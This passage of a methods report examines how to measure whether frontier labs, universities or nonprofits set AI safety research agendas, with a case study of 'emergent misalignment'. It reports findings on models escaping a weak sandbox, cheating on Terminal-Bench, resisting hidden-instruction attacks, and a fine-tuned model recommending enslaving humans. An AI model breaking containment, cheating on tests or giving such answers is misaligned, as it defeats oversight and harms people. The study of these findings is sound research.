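Companies may have influenced the choice of topics more than their adoption share suggests. Most safety datasets from before 2022 tested for social bias. In 2022, Anthropic and Meta released datasets that covered many kinds of harm at once, and Röttger and colleagues credit industry with making this broader approach prominent. Broad datasets became the largest category, with 53 of the 144 datasets. A university team that built its own broad safety test in 2023 might have taken the idea from Anthropic, but Anthropic would get no credit for this in a count of uses. The team might equally have been reacting to ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

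Dataset makers also reuse one another's data. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their items from older ones. QHarm, for example, consists entirely of items from an Anthropic dataset. An analyst who credits QHarm only to the people who assembled it will miss Anthropic's contribution. Recording the source of the items in a separate column avoids this without counting the same use twice.

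Older datasets also have an advantage. The five most popular datasets all date from 2020 or 2022, although 102 of the 144 appeared in 2023 or later. Developers often keep using an old test to compare a new model with earlier ones. A sector that made many datasets in 2020 can therefore have a high adoption share for years after it stops making them. Comparing datasets from the same year reduces this advantage.

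### How far undisclosed tests change the result

The sample of releases dates from July 2024 and covers only what developers had reported by then. Thirteen of the 29 releases came with no safety results, including GPT-4o, then the strongest model on the leaderboard. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4o two weeks later. An analyst should allow some time after each release before recording that a developer reported nothing.

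Of the 16 releases that reported safety results, 11 used undisclosed in-house data, and three of those used no other data. The count of public datasets excludes these in-house tests. The table shows the effect of adding just one in-house test for each of the 11 releases, and the effect of removing TruthfulQA, which developers often present as a capability test.

| Uses counted | Academic or nonprofit | Mixed | Industry alone |
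|---|---|---|---|
| The five most popular datasets | 9 (39%) | 11 (48%) | 3 (13%) |
| The same, without TruthfulQA | 9 (60%) | 3 (20%) | 3 (20%) |
| All five, plus 11 in-house tests | 9 (26%) | 11 (32%) | 14 (41%) |

Each row has a different leader. The last row is a poor measure of adoption, since a company that uses its own test hasn't adopted anyone else's, but it is a better guide to who decides what companies measure. The figure of 11 is a minimum, because a release can use several in-house tests.

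Companies have a good reason to keep some tests private, because models may have seen public benchmarks during training, which makes a high score hard to interpret. Emmerson and colleagues excluded results on the original wording of their items from their final scores for this reason. An undisclosed test avoids the problem, but outsiders can't check what it measures or adopt it.

A reasonable rule for TruthfulQA is to count a release only if its developer presented the result as evidence of safety. A fixed rule based on the dataset's original purpose would be easier to apply, but it would also count many releases whose developers were only trying to show that their model knew more facts.

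### Safety tests in 2026 system cards

More recent documents suggest that frontier labs use both outside and in-house tests, and that the outside tests now often concern hacking and biology. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) lists two outside-built tests among those that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4. One is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from researchers at the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and elsewhere. The other is part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks from the nonprofit FutureHouse. The November edition also lists long virology tasks that Anthropic and SecureBio developed together.

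VCT was still in use a year later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and two days later Anthropic added a note about CAIS's contribution to the VCT evaluation. An analyst who relied on the first version could have missed that outside contribution. The paper that introduced a test is a safer source for identifying its makers than the system card of a lab that uses it.

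In October 2026, Google reported results for Gemini 4 Carbon, a model for software engineering and cybersecurity, on several tests built outside the company. *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists scores of 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can find software flaws; 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests whether it can tell if attackers could exploit them; and 71.0% on Collinear's CWE-bench, which tests whether it can fix them. A competing lab also reporting a score on one of these tests would be stronger evidence of adoption than Google using the test for several models in a row.

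Google also tested Carbon on a Gray Swan benchmark that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, and Carbon resisted every attack. Gray Swan and Collinear are companies, but not frontier labs. Specialist testing companies like these need a separate category, because if an analyst groups them with Google under "industry", Google's use of their tests will look like a lab relying on its own sector.

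Google's use of Terminal-Bench 4.0 reverses the problem with TruthfulQA. Terminal-Bench measures how well a model completes tasks at a computer's command line, but Google also counted how often Carbon cheated on it. Carbon tried to cheat 0.4% of the time and never succeeded. The benchmark's outside makers supplied the tasks, but Google decided to treat cheating on them as a safety measure, so the makers should not get full credit for setting a safety agenda.

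In-house tests remain prominent. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes two that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark checks whether a model can find 1,829 known software vulnerabilities again, and Mythos found 89.6% of them. The second test used more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain the model. Mythos used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios.

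OpenAI's September 2026 summary of its safety results for GPT-6 Astra emphasises material that outsiders would find hard to reproduce, namely difficult requests drawn from real use of its products and attacks by human testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows why dated copies matter. Six days after publishing it, OpenAI added an explanation of which alignment tests it had constructed after training the model.

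An outside organisation that tests a model may not have built the tests it runs. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and the AI evaluation nonprofit METR tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the organisations that tested Gemini 3. Testers influence what the lab measures if they bring their own methods, but the lab influences them if they run its tests to confirm its results. A study should therefore record in separate columns who built each test and who ran it.

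Even a test that every lab uses may have little effect on decisions. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes a trend towards "holistic assessments", in which a lab runs many tests and then judges the overall risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi complains that Anthropic didn't make clear what biology result would have led it to declare the next danger threshold crossed. A benchmark with a published pass mark constrains a lab more than one of 50 scores that its staff weigh privately, but both count equally as adoptions.

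Regulators may also affect which benchmarks labs adopt. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it doesn't name the tests. The accompanying code of practice, published by the European AI Office in July 2025, prioritises four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A benchmark on one of these risks could gain users because it helps companies comply, whoever made it. To check for this, an analyst can measure how the growth in use of benchmarks on these four risks changed after July 2025, and compare that with the change for other benchmarks.

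## Testing the indicators against one another

Checking whether the four indicators measure influence requires evidence other than the counts: documented case histories, researchers' accounts of what changed their plans, and what people did afterward.

### Finding something to check against

An analyst can test an indicator on topics for which acknowledgements, emails or dated drafts show who influenced whom. Someone who doesn't know the answers should apply the indicator. "Goal misgeneralization" would be a useful case, because a footnote shows that a mainly university team took the name from a DeepMind researcher. If an indicator identified the right sector in 14 of 20 such cases, its success rate would be 70%, with a 95% interval from 46% to 88%. That is better than guessing among three sectors, but not reliable enough to decide close cases. Well-documented topics also tend to be famous,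 so the indicator may do worse on obscure ones.

Researchers' own accounts come closest to showing what would have happened without a particular paper, since an interviewer can ask what they would have worked on if they had never seen it. Memories are unreliable, and people may prefer to name an admired source or none at all. Even so, such accounts have exposed a weakness in citation counts. In a survey of 9,000 academics across 15 fields, more than half of the cited papers had only a minor influence. *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) describes interviews with researchers who wrote landmark papers in scientometrics, the quantitative study of science. Their answers suggested that the works they cited had contributed little to their ideas.

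Later behaviour is the easiest evidence to observe. An indicator calculated from papers up to 2024 should help predict which topics outsiders take up in 2025 and whose data they use. Many studies only predict citations. That can't validate a citation count, and it is weak evidence for any other indicator because people cite for many reasons.

An indicator also needs to pass more than one check. Zhao and Zhang discuss two measures of a paper's novelty, both based on unusual combinations of cited journals. Only one agreed with experts' ratings of biomedical papers. A later study found that this measure overlapped with interdisciplinarity, so it may have been partly measuring that instead of novelty. Zhao and Zhang blame the continuing disputes over such measures on the lack of a shared set of correct answers. Some researchers use Nobel-winning papers instead, but there are few of them, and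 the prize rewards uptake as well as novelty.

### A text measure and its checks

Gerow, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring discursive influence across scholarship*, measured how far each document changed the language of later ones. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and let the vocabulary of each topic change over time. A document scores highly if later writing on its topics moves towards its vocabulary. Its overall influence is

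$$I_d = \sum_k \theta_{dk}\,\ell_{dk},$$

where $\theta_{dk}$ is the share of document $d$ that belongs to topic $k$, and $\ell_{dk}$ is the document's estimated influence on that topic.

Gerow and colleagues fitted the model to 251,382 physics abstracts from 1918 to 2015 and to 428,034 full articles from JSTOR, a multidisciplinary archive. The influence scores correlated with citation counts at 0.32 in physics and less than 0.17 in JSTOR. In physics, Nobel laureates' names on papers were associated with more influence than other authors' names. The scores also identified "sleeping beauties", papers rarely cited for years before a sudden burst of attention, better than citations did. A paper's sleeping-beauty score correlated at 0.20 with its influence and 0.05 with its citations.

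The weak correlation with citations is hard to interpret, because a correlation near 1 would make the new measure redundant and one near zero would raise doubts about whether it measured influence. The papers on which the two measures disagree are more informative. The most-cited paper in a collection on computational linguistics introduced the Penn Treebank, a dataset that many people used but which changed the field's concepts very little. Among physics papers that commented on or replied to other papers, 54% had high citations and low influence on language, while 6% had low citations and high influence on language. An alignment benchmark could easily resemble the Treebank, with a large effect on what researchers do and a small one on how they write.

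The measure is flawed for comparing sectors because the model uses each paper's authors, institution and journal to help estimate its influence, which gives an advantage to papers from institutions with an influential record. Gerow and colleagues say that a 1976 economics paper owed much of its high score to its author, journal and publisher. An analyst who wants to know whether labs are influential should leave affiliation out of the model, because otherwise the result will partly reflect the labs' past record.

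Gerow and colleagues also estimated how each topic would have looked without a given document by subtracting the document's estimated effect. This doesn't establish the counterfactual that defines agenda-setting. If another team was about to publish the same finding, the topic would have changed anyway, and the model can't detect that.

### What coming first can show

Adoption lags and first-use dates show who was earlier. The Granger test, named after the economist Clive Granger, asks for more: whether one sector's past helps to predict another's future, beyond what the second sector's own past already predicts. Let $y_t$ be the share of university papers on a topic in quarter $t$, and $x_t$ the share of lab papers. The test fits

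$$y_t = a + \sum_{i=1}^{p} b_i\,y_{t-i} + \sum_{i=1}^{p} c_i\,x_{t-i} + e_t,$$

where $p$ is the number of past quarters included and $e_t$ is the error. It then fits the equation again without the lab terms. If $R_0$ is the sum of squared errors without them, $R_1$ the sum with them and $n$ the number of usable quarters, the test statistic is

$$F = \frac{(R_0 - R_1)/p}{R_1/(n - 2p - 1)}.$$

A large $F$ means that the labs' past data improved the prediction by more than chance would explain. The analyst should also run the test in the other direction, because each sector may help predict the other.

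Alignment topics rarely have enough data for this test. Five years of quarterly figures with $p = 2$ leave 18 usable quarters. Suppose the lab terms cut the sum of squared errors from 120 to 80. Then $F = (40/2)/(80/13) = 3.25$. An $F$ at least this large would happen by chance about 7% of the time, so the result misses the usual 5% cut-off even though the squared errors fell by a third. With ten years of data, the same proportional improvement would happen by chance about 0.1% of the time, but few alignment topics are that old. Two unrelated topics can also pass the test just because both are growing, so the analyst should use changes from quarter to quarter.

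Even a clear pass shows only that one series helps to predict another. There are at least four other explanations.

A new model can be a common cause of both lab and university papers. If lab staff study a model's odd behaviour for three months before its release, and university researchers begin on release day, lab papers will predict university papers even if nobody at a university reads the lab papers. Adding release dates to the equation helps separate this effect from influence, as does checking topics that don't depend on the new model.

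Shared funders can have the same effect. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey from Arb Research, lists the funders of each line of work, and a few names recur. Those for lie detection, for example, are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. If a grantmaker funds the same topic at nonprofits and universities, and the nonprofits start work faster, they will seem to lead. Grant dates and acknowledgements can reveal this shared funding.

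Job changes can distort this test as well as adoption lags. Owain Evans left the University of Oxford in 2022 to start the nonprofit Truthful AI. If he continued a subject he had begun at Oxford, the series would show a university leading a nonprofit. The analyst can repeat the test without authors who have worked in both sectors.

If a lab publishes a finding late, a university group that heard about it at a workshop and published first will appear to lead the lab. The model versions used in the experiments can help show which work is older.

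### The case of "emergent misalignment"

All four indicators can be tested on real data from a recent topic with a clear beginning. In February 2025, a team led by Jan Betley of Truthful AI reported that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small, specialised dataset) on insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated subjects. They called this "emergent misalignment". According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples without telling it that the code was insecure. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of one selection of questions and 5.9% of a larger set, and some answers recommended enslaving humans. The team hadn't planned this; they were studying whether models can describe their own behaviour, and one model rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100.

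Which sector gets credit for the paper depends on how affiliations are counted. Science in Poland's *Narrow AI tuning can trigger harmful behavior, Warsaw study finds* describes a team led from Truthful AI with a co-author at the Warsaw University of Technology, and the blog post *Musing 133* lists four universities among the authors' institutions. Counting only the lead organisation credits the paper to nonprofits, while counting every author's institution credits it to universities as well.

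Labs also contributed without being authors. The team adapted its code dataset from one by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, and could fine-tune GPT-4o only because OpenAI let customers do so.

**Publication share.** *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* calls emergent misalignment "a new agenda" and lists 17 outputs but doesn't divide them by sector. It also lists OpenAI's main paper on the subject under "model diffing", the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model, so a count based only on the emergent misalignment entry could miss it.

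A reference list gives a better, though still rough, count. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites 20 later works that induce, explain, reduce or measure the effect. At least 11 have a university author, at least 8 an author at a frontier lab, such as Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind or Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, and at least 7 an author at a nonprofit. Lab staff are first authors of only two, so the labs' share is 10% by first author and at least 40% by any author. Universities probably have the largest share by either count. But one team at ETH Zürich chose these references, and another team's list might favour different sectors.

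**Citation.** Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, all at OpenAI, write in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) builds directly on the Betley paper, and *Follow the Gradient* (2026) credits it with showing the effect first. The highest concept score and the earliest-paper rule would therefore almost certainly select the same paper.

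A careless search could undercount citations of the paper that coined "emergent misalignment", because some researchers cite the 2025 preprint and others cite the version that *Nature* published in January 2026 under a different title. The *Nature* title doesn't include the term, so a title search for it would miss that version.

The term "emergent misalignment" spread to universities and companies in four months. In June 2025, researchers at Imperial College London reported the effect in models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published results on it. Anthropic researchers used the term in a title that November.

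Relabelling explains little of this. Earlier work showed that fine-tuning could make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, but Domingues and colleagues treat harmful behaviour on unrelated, innocent questions as a separate failure.

**Benchmark adoption.** The original paper's questions and scoring became a benchmark, though the paper wasn't presented as one. Domingues and colleagues say that most studies still use its approach, in which a language model scores answers for alignment and coherence against fixed thresholds. Wang and colleagues took 44 of its prompts and applied a stricter grader. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) used the original evaluation framework, with four files of questions. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used the same thresholds but took its instructions for the scoring model from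 the Imperial group. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reused the insecure-code data and training settings, but it shares several authors with the original paper, so it doesn't count as adoption by others.

The result is less clear for the training data. Of the 49 dataset files that Domingues and colleagues collected from the literature, 16 came from OpenAI's paper and only 5 from the original paper. Another 10 came from later papers led by Truthful AI or its close collaborators, and 4 came from elsewhere. The remaining 14 came from a paper by Chen and colleagues, a group that included people from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Anthropic staff and outside researchers, among them Evans.

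| Credit for Chen and colleagues' 14 files | Frontier labs | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| All to labs | 30 (61%) | 15 (31%) |
| Half to each | 23 (47%) | 22 (45%) |
| All to nonprofits | 16 (33%) | 29 (59%) |

Which sector leads depends on one paper. Many of the files also come in pairs, a milder and a stronger version of the same data. Merging each pair leaves 34 datasets, and labs then at best tie with nonprofits, at 15 each. Both counts cover only the datasets available in one collection and don't show how often people used them.

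| Indicator | Result | Leading sector |
|---|---|---|
| Publication share | Of 20 later works, at least 11 have a university author, 8 a lab author and 7 a nonprofit author | Universities |
| Citation of the concept-introducing paper | Researchers in several sectors credit Betley and colleagues | Nonprofits |
| Term diffusion | First use at a nonprofit in February 2025, then at OpenAI and Imperial in June | Nonprofits |
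| Benchmark adoption, evaluation method | Most studies keep the original approach | Nonprofits |
| Benchmark adoption, training datasets | Labs supplied 33% to 61% of files and nonprofits 31% to 59% | Depends on who gets credit for one paper |

The indicators disagree because different sectors did different parts of the work. A nonprofit found the effect, named it and supplied the usual test. Universities, which have more researchers, contributed to the most follow-up papers. OpenAI produced more training data than the original team did. It also proposed an influential explanation, that fine-tuning strengthens a "misaligned persona" the model had already learned.

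That explanation has itself shaped later research. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) calls it a leading account and tries to trace the personas to their sources in web text. The work comes from the University of Bonn, so a university team is pursuing a question that a lab framed, within a topic that a nonprofit started. The scorecard has no row for this kind of influence, and counting citations by purpose would be the best way to add one.

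The evidence that Truthful AI influenced OpenAI is unusually good. Wang and colleagues say they are extending the earlier work, and they reproduced its main result before adding their own. Four months of data are far too few for a timing test to have shown this influence. We still don't know what the OpenAI team would have studied otherwise.

These points hold even if some details of the original finding are wrong. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) induced the effect but found it much more brittle than earlier work implied. An apparently quick fix depended largely on the length of the training responses. Domingues and colleagues found that the usual misalignment score tracks the overall size of the change well but leaves out much about which behaviours changed.

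### Many groups and few agendas

An older forum comment claimed more broadly that alignment had gained a great many research groups but almost no new agendas. Nearly every agenda on a list the commenter had seen was at least five years old. If that was right, counting papers or groups across the field would mostly show who was working on old agendas, rather than who had originated them.

Someone replied with three possible explanations: researchers had become too modest to propose agendas, the first people in the field were unusually talented, or newcomers found it easier to join an existing agenda than to invent one. The last seems most plausible, because a new group needs a topic that funders and reviewers already recognise.

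The claim is hard to test because it depends on how broadly one defines an agenda. The commenter counted ELK, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, as a new approach to the older problem of scalable oversight, which is how to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Arb Research's review has a separate entry for extracting hidden knowledge. The review also lists emergent misalignment as a new agenda, but someone using the commenter's broader categories might file it under generalisation, along with the 2021 work on goal misgeneralization.

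An analyst could decide how finely to divide agendas, date each one by the earliest document that fits a definition that doesn't rely on the agenda's name, and then count groups and agendas each year. For example, a rise from 15 groups and 12 agendas to 90 groups and 15 agendas would support the commenter. Counts for the most recent years need caution because a new agenda may still look like a single odd result. In February 2025, for example, emergent misalignment was one paper.

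### What a study should report

The study should publish what a reader needs to repeat the count and change any rule that seems unfair. This includes the full list of documents with dates and archived copies, the search terms, the sector given to each organisation, and the rules for joint papers, fellows and people who changed jobs. Documents whose sector is unknown should stay on the list. If a language model collected or labelled anything, a person should check a sample against the originals. After Arb Research published its review, a commenter reported that the three outputs listed for one organisation had correct links but titles that seemed invented.

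A study should report every result under at least two rules for assigning credit, chosen before the count. Fractional and any-author credit work for papers. For benchmarks, the study can credit joint work entirely to each sector in turn. It can name a leading sector if the rules agree on one. Otherwise, it should give the range and identify the decision that produces it, as in "Labs supplied between 33% and 61% of the dataset files, depending on who gets credit for one joint paper."

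Two groups' ranges can overlap even when the same group leads under every rule. Suppose labs have 50% and nonprofits 45% under one rule, and 40% and 30% under another. Labs lead both times, but their range of 40% to 50% overlaps the nonprofits' range of 30% to 45%. The study should therefore print the shares for each rule side by side, as well as the ranges.

A range across rules also leaves out sampling error and missing documents. A small study should therefore give the counts next to the percentages. Every study should also report what evidence beyond timing, if any, connects the sectors. Without such evidence, a study can show that one sector came first, but not that it led the others.
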